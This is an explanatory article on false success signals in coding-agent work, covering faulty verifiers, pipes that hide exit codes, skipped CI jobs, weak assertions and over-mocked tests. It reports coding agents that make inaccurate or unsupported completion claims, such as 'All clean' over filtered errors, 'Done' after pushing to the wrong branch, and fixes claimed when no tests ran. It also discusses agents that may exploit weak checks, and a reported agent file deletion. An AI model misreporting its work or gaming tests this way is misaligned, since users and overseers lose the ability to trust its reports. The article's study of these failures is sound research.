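# False success signals from faulty verifiers in coding-agent work

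## What is a false success signal?

A false success signal, or *false pass*, is a verdict of success on a coding agent's work when that work is wrong or was never checked. Coding agents use a large language model to read a codebase, edit files and run commands, often for many steps between human messages. To find out whether an edit worked, an agent runs a *verifier*, which is any program or model that returns a verdict on the agent's work. It may be a test suite, a build command, a grading script or sometimes a second model that reviews the result. An agent that receives a false pass has little reason to keep working and will probably tell the user that the task is done.

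### The agent loop

Coding agents from different companies run on much the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model sends it a prompt containing the user's request. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model replies with a final message, and the loop itself doesn't test whether that message is true.

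Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual page for the company's coding agent, lists six likely steps for a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them, and runs the suite again. The second run provides evidence for stopping, but the model usually decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude ordinarily stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and the user then checks the work by hand. The user can also set a goal, such as a page-performance score of 90 or above, and a separate evaluator model then tests that condition each time the agent tries to stop. The stopping decision then depends on another verifier, and a false pass from the evaluator would also end the work too early.

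The model's only evidence of a test run is the text the command adds to its prompt, and much can go wrong before that text arrives.

### One bug fix, five links

Five links connect what the user wanted to what the agent reports: the requirement, the oracle, the harness, the signal and the completion claim. A small bug is enough to show them. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of research on tests that language models write or judge, uses the function isLeapYear as its running example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years, but 1900 is not. Suppose the function checks only for divisibility by 4, so it returns true for 1900, and a user asks an agent to fix it.

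The *requirement* is what the function ought to do, and users seldom write it out in full. If a user writes "century years are not leap years", the agent can follow the request exactly, wrongly treat 2000 as a non-leap year, and write a test that expects the same wrong result. Every later step then works as designed, but the function is still wrong.

The *oracle* is the part of the verifier that defines the correct outcome, here an assertion that isLeapYear(1900) returns false. Even with a complete requirement, the test runs and passes on a patch that treats every century year as a common year, because the assertion doesn't cover 2000, which is a leap year. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traced a real case of the same kind in Django, a Python web framework. The task was to make a wrapper around an output stream forward an explicit "flush", an instruction to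 send buffered text immediately. A Qwen coding model instead added a flush to the wrapper's write method. The official test writes some text, flushes, writes again, and asserts that the underlying stream received a flush at some point, so the writes alone satisfied it. The explicit flush still did nothing, and the patch also broke output objects that support writing but not flushing.

Weak oracles are common because many programs have no easy and complete way to check whether an output is right. Anyone can look up whether 1900 was a leap year, but most hard cases have no such reference. Testers have known about this *oracle problem* for decades. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, is the usual reference and collects 694 publications on oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012. The partial answers include formal specifications, comparison with an earlier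 version of the program, and watching for obvious faults such as crashes. Where none is adequate, a person has to judge. Mughal and Bilal also ask what one could point to in defending the verdict. This question matters for agents in particular, because an assertion that encodes a written specification can look identical to one that encodes a model's guess. If the agent that misunderstood the leap-year rule also writes the test, the test will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

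The *test harness* sets up the environment, starts the tests and turns their results into a verdict. It can report a false success even when the assertion is correct, for instance by importing an old installed copy of isLeapYear instead of the edited file, or by returning success when it finds no test directory. Harness faults can also make correct code fail. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a study of independent checking for agent-built software, describes a harness that called every test function without arguments. Tests that needed arguments crashed on every program, including the reference implementation. The defect affected 282 of the 323 tests that the study had counted as invalid, and the release gate had counted those crashes as failures. The researchers found the defect only after the runs were over.

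The *signal* is whatever reaches the agent: an exit status (the number a command returns when it ends, by convention zero for success), a summary line, or a log. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session between a developer and an agent in which the agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, and filtered the output to lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line gave the number of files and said that Biome had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." Later validation showed that Biome can print this summary alongside error messages, and found a formatting error whose message the filter had removed.

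The *completion claim* comes last. It is the agent's statement that the task is done or verified, and it can go beyond what the signal shows even when the signal is accurate. In another session from the same study, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done." The tests were genuine, but the agent had pushed to a branch in the main repository. The pull request (the proposed change that the user wanted updated) tracked a branch in a contributor's separate copy, so it received none of the changes.

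Claims that go beyond the evidence seem to be fairly common. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 sampled work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). That figure covers every kind of misstatement, including miscounted files and wrong technical explanations, so it isn't a rate of false passes. It does suggest that fixing verifiers wouldn't fully solve the problem.

### Pass, failure and no verdict

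A two-by-two table can show whether the work is correct and whether the verifier passed it. Software checks need a third column for verdicts, because a check may also crash, time out or never start.

| | Verifier returns success | Verifier returns failure | Check did not run or could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work is correct | Correct pass | False rejection | No verdict |
| Work is wrong | False pass | Correct rejection | No verdict |

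The last column is useful only if the harness records when a check never ran. Many harnesses don't, so they count such a check as a success or a failure. If they count it as a success, it is a false pass even when the work is correct, because the check never tested the work.

Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness for test oracles. Let G be the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and let D be the oracle a tester actually has. D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a) for any observed behaviour a, meaning that whatever D accepts is right. D is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that D accepts everything that is right. A false pass breaks soundness, and a false rejection breaks completeness. They also define an oracle as a partial function, which may return neither true nor false for some behaviours, so the definition allows for the cases in the third column.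 An oracle that rejects everything is trivially sound, and one that accepts everything is trivially complete, but oracles cannot in general be both. Even when the oracle is sound, the harness can return success without running it.

Treating a test run that ended without a verdict as a failure can corrupt the evidence that a test works. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a system that builds training tasks and benchmarks from software repositories, ran each test suite before and after the developers' fix and kept the tasks where the exit status changed from failure to success. Manual inspection found that some of these tasks did not belong. In one, an import error before the fix had crashed the test framework while it was still collecting the tests. After the fix, all 21 tests ran and passed, so the exit status changed as required even though no test had failed.

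Gao records a runner error before the target test as "unknown". Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, similarly recommends that in everyday use every acceptance record should be marked accepted, rejected or indeterminate. Work with an indeterminate result is neither accepted nor rejected, and the remedy is to run the verification again. Jarmak also ties each verdict to one exact version of the code, so a pass does not carry over to a later version, however small the edit.

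### Fail-to-pass, pass-to-pass and hidden tests

Much of the evidence about verifiers comes from benchmarks that reuse real repairs. The best known, SWE-bench, takes resolved issues from open-source Python projects and asks a model to produce the fix. Two sets of tests grade the result. *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the code before the developers' fix and pass after it. *Pass-to-pass tests* pass on both versions. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, a submission must pass every test in both sets, and the model sees none of them. Tests that the agent cannot see are *hidden tests*. A check that the agent chooses, writes or runs is a *self-test*. Self-tests inform the agent's claim and hidden tests grade the work afterwards, so the two can easily disagree.

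In the leap-year example, the assertion about 1900 is fail-to-pass. An assertion about 2000 is pass-to-pass, because the buggy function already got 2000 right. Only the assertion about 2000 would catch the patch that treats no century year as a leap year.

A test's label applies to a particular pair of code versions. *StatePortal* (2026), a paper on testing interactive software, makes this point and adds that only running the suite on both versions can establish the labels. It also studies repairs for which the project had no fail-to-pass test. In these cases the existing tests pass on both the broken and the repaired code, so passing them doesn't indicate whether the bug is gone.

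A fail-to-pass label also shows only that a test can detect the original bug, not whether it can detect a wrong repair. The Django flush test failed on the original code and passed on the official fix, but it passed on the bad repair as well as the good ones.

Hidden tests produce false rejections as well. OpenAI describes a task from pylint, a Python code checker, in which the tests import a helper function called get_annotation. The issue text never mentions that name, so a valid solution that organises its code differently fails with an import error. The benchmark scores it as a failure even though the tests never checked its behaviour. In another task, the developers' change fixed three issues and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model covered only one. That fault is a mismatch between the requirement and the oracle, so a better harness would not remove it.

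### Misled, careless or exploiting

In a false pass, the work is wrong, but a check seems to have passed and the agent confidently reports success. This can have at least three causes, which usually look the same to an observer but need different remedies. A faulty check may have misled the agent, the agent may have misread a correct result, or it may have satisfied a check that it had reason to think inadequate. Repairing the verifier helps in the first case but not the second. In the third, it may only give the agent a different check to satisfy.

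*Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in running systems, gives a fairly clear example of a false success signal misleading an agent. In an altered version of one task, an outside process that the agent could not reach reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. Agents reported the fault resolved in 11 of 17 runs, each time after a test write had succeeded in the one-second gap before the fault returned. On the unaltered task, agents repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. They had still relied on a single successful write, which a stricter reader could call careless.

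Gao describes a clearer case of carelessness. Devstral, a model working on Django, introduced an undefined name into a function that the test runner needed in order to start. The agent claimed a fix, although both requested suites had crashed before running any tests and produced no results. When Gao bypassed the startup fault, both target tests ran and failed.

An agent would be exploiting the test if it read the lone assertion about 1900 and wrote a special case for that year, knowing that the rule is more general. But a model that misunderstood buffering could have written the same faulty flush patch as one that saw what the assertion would accept and did no more than that.

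The record of an agent's work often does not show whether it knowingly exploited a faulty verifier. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study in which agents rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in its own verifiers, two of which accepted incorrect work. One task was meant to show that agents could solve partial differential equations, but its checks never required a solver. The three strongest models wrote real solvers anyway, so a weak check does not prove that an agent exploited it. The paper states that its audit does not establish the agents' intent. Jarmak notes more generally that a log of commands, edits and test results may reveal an invalid action without showing whether the agent recognised a weakness in the check. A visible reasoning trace can add evidence, but such traces are sometimes incomplete or misleading.

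The cause of a false success report can also be hard to determine in real sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzes 20,574 of them. In one, a developer asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documents and code and run executable checks, that all 10 items were in place, and that the whole chain was functional. The developer replied with an error showing that the database had no column called extra_ips. The researchers recorded the cause as "Cannot Determine".

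## How can a command report success when no check has run?

Some false passes happen because no test ran and some step between the test runner and the agent reported that as a success. The fault is usually in ordinary shell commands or build settings. Finding it requires tracing the exit status from the program that produces it to the agent that reads it.

### What a test runner returns

A command returns an exit status, which is zero for success and any other number for failure. This status is separate from the printed output, so a command can print an error message and still return zero. Build systems and agent software often rely on the exit status because they can read it without interpreting text.

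The Python test runner pytest uses its exit code to show how a run ended, and pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven possible codes. Pytest first searches the given files and folders for test functions, a stage called collection. It returns 0 if it collected tests and all of them passed, 1 if some of them failed, 4 if the command line was wrong and 5 if it collected no tests. The other three codes cover an interruption by the user, an internal error and too many warnings.

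So pytest does not report an empty run as a success by default. Many programs that read the exit status check only whether it is zero, so they can't distinguish an empty run from a failed test, but they don't produce a false pass. Projects can remove this protection, since the same page points to a plugin for changing the status when pytest collects no tests.

*SWE-Factory* provides the best evidence that exit status is reliable. Its generated scripts run the test command, save the exit status on the next line and print it after a fixed marker. To check this method, *SWE-Factory* ran the tests in 1,059 environments before and after the developers' fix and labeled the test reports by hand. It excluded 24 cases in which the environment did not build and 9 in which the script returned no valid status, usually because it lacked an explicit exit statement or stopped unexpectedly. The exit status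 matched the manual label in all 2,085 remaining reports.

That strongly supports reading the runner's own status in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, but the conditions were favourable. The script saved the status immediately after the test command, and every environment had already passed the system's own check that the tests succeed on the developers' fix. The 33 excluded cases, about 1.6% of the total, were also the ones with no verdict. The manual labels were only "pass" and "fail", so both the human reader and the script counted a suite that crashed on startup as a failure, and neither recorded that no test had run. Such crashes explain the unsuitable benchmark tasks mentioned earlier, which made up 60 of the 778 task instances selected by exit status.

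In *EnvPilot*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) present an agent that prepares the environment a project needs to run. They count a setup as successful only if the test runner starts, runs the tests and finishes with a summary such as "5 passed, 2 failed". An agent that installs every dependency but runs no tests has failed. Failed assertions don't count against the setup, because the environment can be sound even if the project has bugs. Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, EnvBench, for relying on zero exit codes and static analysis without running tests. An installer's zero exit code may be accurate, but it covers only the installation. The stricter standard relies on a language model to read the logs and decide whether the setup succeeded, which adds another verifier that can be wrong.

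### How a pipe hides a failure

Everything a command prints goes into the model's prompt, so agents have a reason to shorten long test logs. They often do this with a *pipe*, a vertical bar that sends one command's output to another. In `pytest tests | tail -5`, the program `tail` prints only the last five lines of pytest's output.

By default, a Bash pipeline returns the exit status of its last command, according to GNU's *Pipelines*, a page of the Bash manual. If a test fails while pytest's output is piped into tail, pytest returns 1, but tail returns 0 because it successfully printed its five lines. Bash then returns tail's 0 for the whole pipeline, so any software that checks only the exit status treats the command as successful.

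With Bash's pipefail option on, the pipeline instead returns the status of the rightmost command that failed, or zero if every command succeeded. The table applies both rules to pytest, assuming that tail succeeds.

| What happened | pytest alone | Piped through tail | Piped through tail with pipefail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A test failed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The command line was wrong | 4 | 0 | 4 |
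| pytest collected no tests | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A version of the Korn shell introduced the `pipefail` option in 1998, but it is still off by default in Bash. In *Add set -o pipefail*, Weeks proposed adding it to POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, and the standard's maintainers accepted the proposal. Weeks argued that most pipelines in shell scripts expect every command to succeed, so checking only the last command's status isn't enough.

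The search program grep returns 1 when it finds no matching line, so `pytest | grep FAILED` normally returns 0, the code for success, if a test fails and 1 if they all pass. With the shell's pipefail option on, it returns 1 either way. An agent that filters test output like this has to read the text, because the exit code doesn't reliably indicate whether the tests passed.

Background commands have a similar problem, because Bash returns zero immediately without waiting for them to finish. An agent that starts a long test suite in the background therefore gets a success status even if the tests later fail.

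### A test directory that had moved

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) shows how a pipe and one outdated line of documentation can together produce a false pass. The example is pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code. Its repository has a file of instructions for coding agents, AGENTS.md, which gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. The developers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds` on July 14, 2026, then edited AGENTS.md twice without updating the command.

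In one run, the researchers planted a small bug by negating a condition and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix it. The agent fixed the bug and ran the documented test command, piping its output through tail. The directory named in the command no longer existed, so pytest ran no tests and returned an error, but the shell returned tail's exit code of zero, which signals success. The output showed that no tests had run, and the agent needed two more attempts to get a real result. When AGENTS.md gave the right path, the agent needed only one test command.

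The full experiment used three outdated instructions from three open-source projects: the pyflow test command, a file location in cog, which packages machine-learning models, and a procedure for adding a component to aghub. The researchers prepared three versions of each instruction file, with the line left outdated, corrected or removed, and kept the code and tasks the same. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked on 22 bug-fixing tasks in Claude Code. The researchers ran each combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs, and graded the final code from every run on the original tests.

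Whether agents followed an outdated line in the instruction file seems to have depended on whether the task led them to it. They used the old test command in 78 of 80 runs and the old procedure in 55 of 80. They used the old file location in none of 84 runs, but no task in those runs needed that file. Only 2 of the 133 runs that followed an outdated line cited the instruction file beforehand, so someone reading the log would have had trouble tracing the mistake to its source.

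In 64 of the 80 runs with the outdated test command, at least one call to the old path ran no tests. Claude Code flagged none of these calls as an error, because the agents had piped the output through `tail` or `head`. One of these empty calls was the first check of the fix in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, compared with none of its 40 runs with the corrected command. In nearly all of its other runs with the outdated command, Sonnet had already encountered the broken command while trying to reproduce the bug.

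With the outdated pyflow command, 79 of 80 runs still fixed the bug, as judged by the original tests. The number was the same when the command was corrected or removed. A benchmark that scores only the final code would therefore miss the problem, and one that counts every test command as verification would record a fix as verified even though the command ran no tests.

The agents probably recovered because they could still read the command's printed output. In all 40 Sonnet runs, the first empty call printed that the folder was missing and that no tests had run, and Sonnet then ran the real tests. Haiku often had less information, because 16 of its 38 runs that used the old path discarded error messages by sending them to /dev/null. It still ran tests at a working path later in 36 of the 38. The detour added about two tool calls per Sonnet run (7.8 against 5.8), a difference that the researchers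 label exploratory. They detected no difference for Haiku.

No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, possibly because the tasks asked only for a code fix. The same dead command would still be there for the next session. The high recovery rate may not carry over to harder work or to other agents, because most of the bugs were small, planted by the researchers, and detectable by the projects' own tests, and both models came from one company and ran in one harness.

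Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest several safeguards but did not test them. Software that loads an instruction file could flag paths that don't exist. An agent could treat "no tests ran" as a failure, tell the user about the missing path, and propose the one-line correction. Turning on pipefail would have preserved pytest's error status in an ordinary pipe to tail, although an agent that had discarded the error text might still be unable to identify the cause.

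An agent is less able to recover when its next step is destructive. In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, reported that Google's coding agent Gemini CLI had destroyed his files. According to his account, as summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, a command to create a folder failed, the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files. This is plausible because a move command can treat the name of a missing folder as a new file name, so that each file replaces the one before.

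It is less clear whether the failed command had reported success. The evidence is the agent's own apology, which a user quoted in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage. The agent wrote that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently", but this was a guess after the event. The agent may just as well have received an error and ignored it.

### Skipped jobs that count as successes

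Continuous integration (CI) services can also report success for a check that never ran. These services run a project's checks automatically when someone proposes a change, and a project can require certain checks to pass before anyone merges the change. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports "Success" and doesn't prevent a merge, even if the check is required.

A skip can happen for ordinary reasons. GitHub's *Control jobs with conditions* gives the example of a deployment job that runs only in a repository with a particular name. In any other copy of the project, GitHub skips the job and displays "This check was skipped", but still reports the status as a success.

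In May 2020, GitHub added "skipped" as a separate conclusion to distinguish checks that never started from checks that someone cancelled, according to its *Introducing the skipped check run and check suite conclusion* (2020). But GitHub still counts a skipped check as a success for later jobs that depend on it and for the merge rule. An agent that looks only at whether the required checks allow a merge will not learn that one of them never ran. GitHub also lets anyone with write access to a repository set the state of any status check, so a green mark can appear even if no check ran.

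On GitHub, different ways of skipping a check can have opposite results. Projects can set a workflow to run only when certain folders change, so that fixing a typo in the README doesn't trigger the JavaScript tests. An older GitHub page, *Troubleshooting required status checks*, warns that a required check skipped this way stays "pending" and blocks the merge.

CircleCI, another CI service, planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes but dropped the idea. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* announces that the company will send no status for skipped jobs, so that required checks have to run and pass before a merge. This is safer for anyone who reads a green mark as evidence, but a job skipped for a good reason can then hold up a harmless change.

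### A release gate that counted only violations

In the pyflow case, the runner reported an error and the pipe lost it. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate whose own decision rule produced the false pass. A release gate is a set of checks that software must pass before it ships. This one guarded a system that searches stored sensor readings for specified conditions. On one run, it reported PASS after 48 seconds, although only six of its eight consistency checks had run, and neither of the two checks that confirm the system reports nothing when it should. The missing checks did not affect the exit status.

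The original problem was a database that nobody had initialised in the test environment. Five layers then absorbed the error:

1. The environment waited for one database to be ready but not for the other, so the second was already answering requests, with "not found", before it had been set up.
2. The step that loads the test data caught the error, turned it into a warning and continued.
3. Each affected check recorded an empty result and the status "unavailable".
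4. The gate counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result, and never compared their number with the number expected.
5. A second rule took a placeholder meaning "no answer" as a sign that there was no inconsistency.

Most of these steps look reasonable alone, and marking a check as unavailable when it can't run is correct. Together, they let builds pass for about two weeks while the database was missing. The only visible sign of trouble was the short running time, which people tend to welcome.

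The gate's first rule was to pass if there were no violations among the checks that returned a result. If no check returned a result, there were no violations to find, so the gate passed. The statement "every check that returned a result succeeded" is true in that case, which logicians call *vacuous truth*. Neither of the two checks on unwanted detections returned a result, and only six of the eight consistency checks did. The rule did not take into account which checks should have run, so it could not detect the missing results in either group.

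The second rule combined the results with a logical "and", then failed the run if the outcome was false. With no results to combine, the outcome was the "no answer" placeholder, which isn't equal to false, so an empty run passed this rule too.

Jeon's repair added a third verdict, "unable to determine", and made it fail the build. In the same notation, the repaired logic is roughly this:

- If |V| > 0, the verdict is a violation.
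- If |V| = 0 and |R| = |E|, the verdict is a pass.
- If |V| = 0 and |R| < |E|, the verdict is "unable to determine".

The gate now calculates the expected number of checks from their definitions, because a number fixed in the code would be wrong as soon as someone added a check and forgot to update it. The second rule now tests whether the outcome is anything other than true, which catches the placeholder. Each part of the gate also prints how many checks ran and how many should have run. The strict behaviour switches on automatically in CI and stays off on developers' machines, where a database may be missing for good reason.

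The next build failed on the same count, six of eight consistency checks, that had been passing for two weeks. The build passed again only once the counts were complete, at eight of eight and seven of seven. Jeon also reports 11 regression tests for the new decision rule, six of which failed on the old code because it passed runs in which nothing had been evaluated.

Adding a third value besides success and failure isn't enough by itself. GitHub records skipped jobs with a separate value, but its merge rule counts that value as a success. Jeon's third verdict works because it stops the build.

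Jeon recommends testing every gate with an input for which no check runs, a kind of negative control. Inputs that always produce results would never expose the defect, and reading the code may not either. Jeon had written a script that scans files for identifying terms before each commit, and it had the same defect. When given only a file it was set to skip, it read nothing and returned zero. Jeon had read the script several times while changing other parts of it but found the defect only by running it.

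The release-gate case is one author's account of an anonymised system that outsiders cannot inspect. Jeon doesn't record how many systems turned out to be free of the fault, so the account can't show how common it is. Jeon also claims only that the two rules that decided this run were faulty, and leaves open whether the gate's other rules were. But anyone can reproduce the mechanism without trusting the account, by counting the violations in an empty list.

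Jeon points out that the repaired gate could detect when a check hadn't run, but its verdict still didn't depend on whether a detector had found the condition it was supposed to find. The gate only printed that result to the console. Separate work on the same system later found a detector that was firing by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points because of a rounding error in unrelated data. If the detector had stopped firing, every expected check would still have run, and the build would have passed.

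## How can a test run, pass and still accept wrong code?

A test can run to completion on the edited code and pass even though the code is wrong. The exit status is accurate and the harness works as intended, so the safeguards against empty runs don't catch the error. The weakness is in the test itself, usually in its assertions or choice of inputs.

### Tests with no assertion

The simplest weak test calls a function and ignores the answer. Here it is for the faulty leap-year function, which returns true for 1900:

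```python
def test_century_year():
    is_leap_year(1900)
```

This test fails only if the call crashes. That is worth knowing, but the test would pass whatever the function returned.

Many of the test changes that coding agents make have only weak visible assertions or none. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in 2,807 GitHub repositories, from December 2024 to July 2025. They combined each pull request's changes to a test file into one patch, which gave 86,156 patches, and searched the added lines for assertion patterns from common testing frameworks. They sorted the patches into eight categories, five of which count as weak: no assertion, a check that a value exists, a true-or-false assertion that compares no values, a check that a mock was called, and a match with a saved snapshot. The three strong categories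 are comparisons of values; checks of errors, types or contents; and combinations of several such checks. By this count, 80.2% of the patches had weak assertions or none.

That figure probably overstates the problem. If an agent changes one setup line in a file full of good assertions, the patch contains no assertion and counts as weak. In newly created files, where the patch is the whole file, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The scheme also works poorly for some functions. `assert not is_leap_year(1900)` is the right test for the leap-year bug, but it would count as weak because it compares no values. An equality check, however, counts as strong even if it checks the wrong property. The pattern matcher agreed with human labels on 86.7% of a sample of 384 patches. Codex accounted for 65% of the pull requests. Even so, no agent put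 strong assertions in more than about two thirds of its new test files.

Banik and colleagues found that pull requests in the strongest assertion category had 1.28 times the odds of being merged as those with only weak assertions, after adjusting for size, popularity, agent, language and type of task. Any penalty from reviewers for weak tests was not obvious in the unadjusted merge rates, which were 72.6% for pull requests with only weak assertions and 59.7% for the strongest category. But the strongest category contained much larger changes in more popular repositories.

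### Missing cases

Most serious tests assert something, but only for the inputs that someone thought of. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives the example of a bug in the PHP interpreter's `range` function, which builds a list of values between two limits. The bug made `range` treat some mixed pairs of arguments as two strings.

```php
range(9.9, []);    // crashed the interpreter
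range(9.9, '0');   // valid, should return a list of numbers
```

The developers corrected the faulty condition that checked the arguments. A defensive patch instead throws an error just before the point where the crash occurred if either argument isn't a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive one also rejects the second call, which PHP is supposed to accept. Along with their fix, the developers added a test that checks that call's exact output, and the defensive patch fails it. Without that test, the two patches would get the same score.

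### Expected values copied from the code

Every assertion about a result needs an expected value, and the easiest place to get one is the program itself. Suppose an agent runs the faulty leap-year function, sees `True`, and writes that down as the expected answer:

```python
def test_1900():
    assert is_leap_year(1900) is True
```

If a test's expected output is recorded from buggy code, the test passes while the bug remains and fails once the bug is correctly fixed. Recording current behaviour is a sensible way to check that a refactoring didn't change it, but it can't show that the behaviour was right.

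Language models are prone to this mistake. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which generated assertions tended to match what the program did rather than what it should have done. In one experiment on benchmarks of single functions, tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, down from 25%.

A written requirement seems to help. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment on ten real bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs. The researchers described the intended behaviour for each bug in plain language and asked five models to write the oracles. The oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program under test. Ten bugs from one library is a small sample, and the researchers suspect that the models' training data strongly influenced which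 oracles were correct. Still, the experiment suggests that copying the program's behaviour isn't inevitable when the model has another source for the answer.

### Mocks that replace the code under test

A *mock* is a stand-in for a real object such as a database or a bank connection. The test decides what the mock returns and can check how the program used it. Mocks make tests fast, and they are often the only practical way to simulate a network failure. They become a problem when the mock replaces the very thing that the test should examine:

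```python
import cal
from unittest.mock import patch

def test_1900():
    with patch("cal.is_leap_year", return_value=False):
        assert cal.is_leap_year(1900) is False
```

The real function never runs here. The assertion only confirms that the mock returns the value that the test gave it.

Real examples are harder to spot. Gao, whose study supplied the Django flush case, also searched 2,283 agent submissions for check scripts that used stand-ins. The search found 35 candidates, and five qualified for closer study. All five scripts passed on both the unrepaired and the repaired code, so a pass was no evidence of a repair. One script looks like a genuine test because it imported the real Django and ran part of its database layer. But a mock supplied the query results, so the script never ran the code that orders them in SQL, which was the subject of the task. Two of the five agents submitted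 their work after their simulations succeeded, and the other three ran out of budget. All five patches failed direct tests of the real code.

Agents use mocks more often than other committers. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of others. They detected mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the names of variables and functions. This method cannot show whether a given mock replaced the wrong thing.

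A mock can also make a test stricter. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment function that may contact a bank up to three times but should retry only after a timeout. In the test, a mock bank times out on the first call and approves the second. A faulty version of the function keeps looping after the approval and contacts the bank a third time. The correct and faulty versions both return true, so an assertion about the result passes on both. An assertion that the bank received exactly two calls fails on the faulty one.

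Getting such details right appears to be harder than getting a test to pass. Ning and colleagues removed the mock code from 165 Java and Python test suites and asked six models and three coding agents to restore it. The agents, which all ran on the same DeepSeek model, passed 71% to 89% of the Java tests, while that model passed 44% without tools. On the Python tasks, however, the agents' assertions about mocks matched the reference assertions less closely than those of the six standalone models. The agents' average F1 score was 44.6, against 72.4 for the models, where 100 is a perfect match. Some of this gap comes from agents that ran out of time and delivered nothing, and an assertion can differ from the reference without being wrong. Still, feedback from passing tests didn't lead the agents to the intended checks.

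### An assertion on the wrong event: the Django flush repair

The test in the Django flush case used a mock properly and had a real assertion, which makes its weakness easy to miss. Django's commands print through a wrapper around an output stream. Riccardi reported in *flush() on self.stdout/stderr management commands doesn't work* that during a long database migration, the name of the current step appeared only after the step had finished. The command called the wrapper's flush method, but the call had no effect because the wrapper inherited the method from a Python base class, where it does nothing. An earlier ticket on Django's bug tracker had already identified this cause.

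A correct repair forwards the call to the underlying stream, if that stream supports flushing:

```python
def flush(self):
    if hasattr(self._out, "flush"):
        self._out.flush()
```

Devstral wrote a repair of this kind in both of its runs. The Qwen patch, the same in both runs, changed the write method instead. In simplified form:

```python
def write(self, message):
    self._out.write(message)
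    self._out.flush()
```

The official test gives the wrapper a mock stream that records flushes. Its steps are roughly these:

```python
out.write("Working...")
out.flush()
out.write("OK")
assert stream.flush.called
```

With the Qwen patch, the two writes alone satisfy the assertion. Gao traced every recorded flush to the line that caused it. Gao then tested explicit flushing separately and tried an output object that can write but can't flush.

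| Version of the code | Official test | Flushes caused by the explicit call | Separate test of explicit flush | Output object without flush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fails | 0 | Fails | Works |
| Official fix | Passes | 1 | Passes | Works |
| Qwen patch (both runs) | Passes | 0 | Fails | Breaks |
| Devstral patches (both runs) | Passes | 1 | Passes | Works |

The separate test needs one extra line, which clears the mock's record after the write:

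```python
out.write("Working...")
stream.flush.reset_mock()
out.flush()
assert stream.flush.called
```

After the reset, a flush caused by the earlier write no longer counts, so only the explicit call can satisfy the assertion. The Qwen patch fails the new test, and the official fix and both Devstral patches pass. A program may still flush on every write, as long as an explicit flush also works.

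Gao puts the limit of the official test in a short argument. Let T be its results on the original code, the agent's patch and the official fix, and let O be 1 if an explicit flush reaches the stream after a reset and 0 if it doesn't. Then

T(Qwen) = T(Devstral) = (fail, pass, pass), but O(Qwen) = 0 and O(Devstral) = 1.

Any rule based only on T must give both patches the same verdict, so it can't be right about both.

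The practical harm is limited. The Qwen patch flushes after every write, so it would probably have fixed the delay that Riccardi noticed. The clearest problem is with output objects that can't flush.

The official test has another gap. Gao expected one flush from the official fix and observed two. The extra one seems to come from Python's cleanup. Python closes the wrapper when destroying it, and closing calls flush. With this extra flush, the official fix passes even if someone deletes the explicit flush from the test. To confirm the explanation, Gao removed the explicit flush, sent the writes directly to the underlying stream and kept a reference to the wrapper so that Python couldn't destroy it. The extra flush disappeared and the assertion failed. A later ticket on Django's tracker describes errors from the same wrapper when cleanup happens after its stream has closed.

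### Other repairs in the same study

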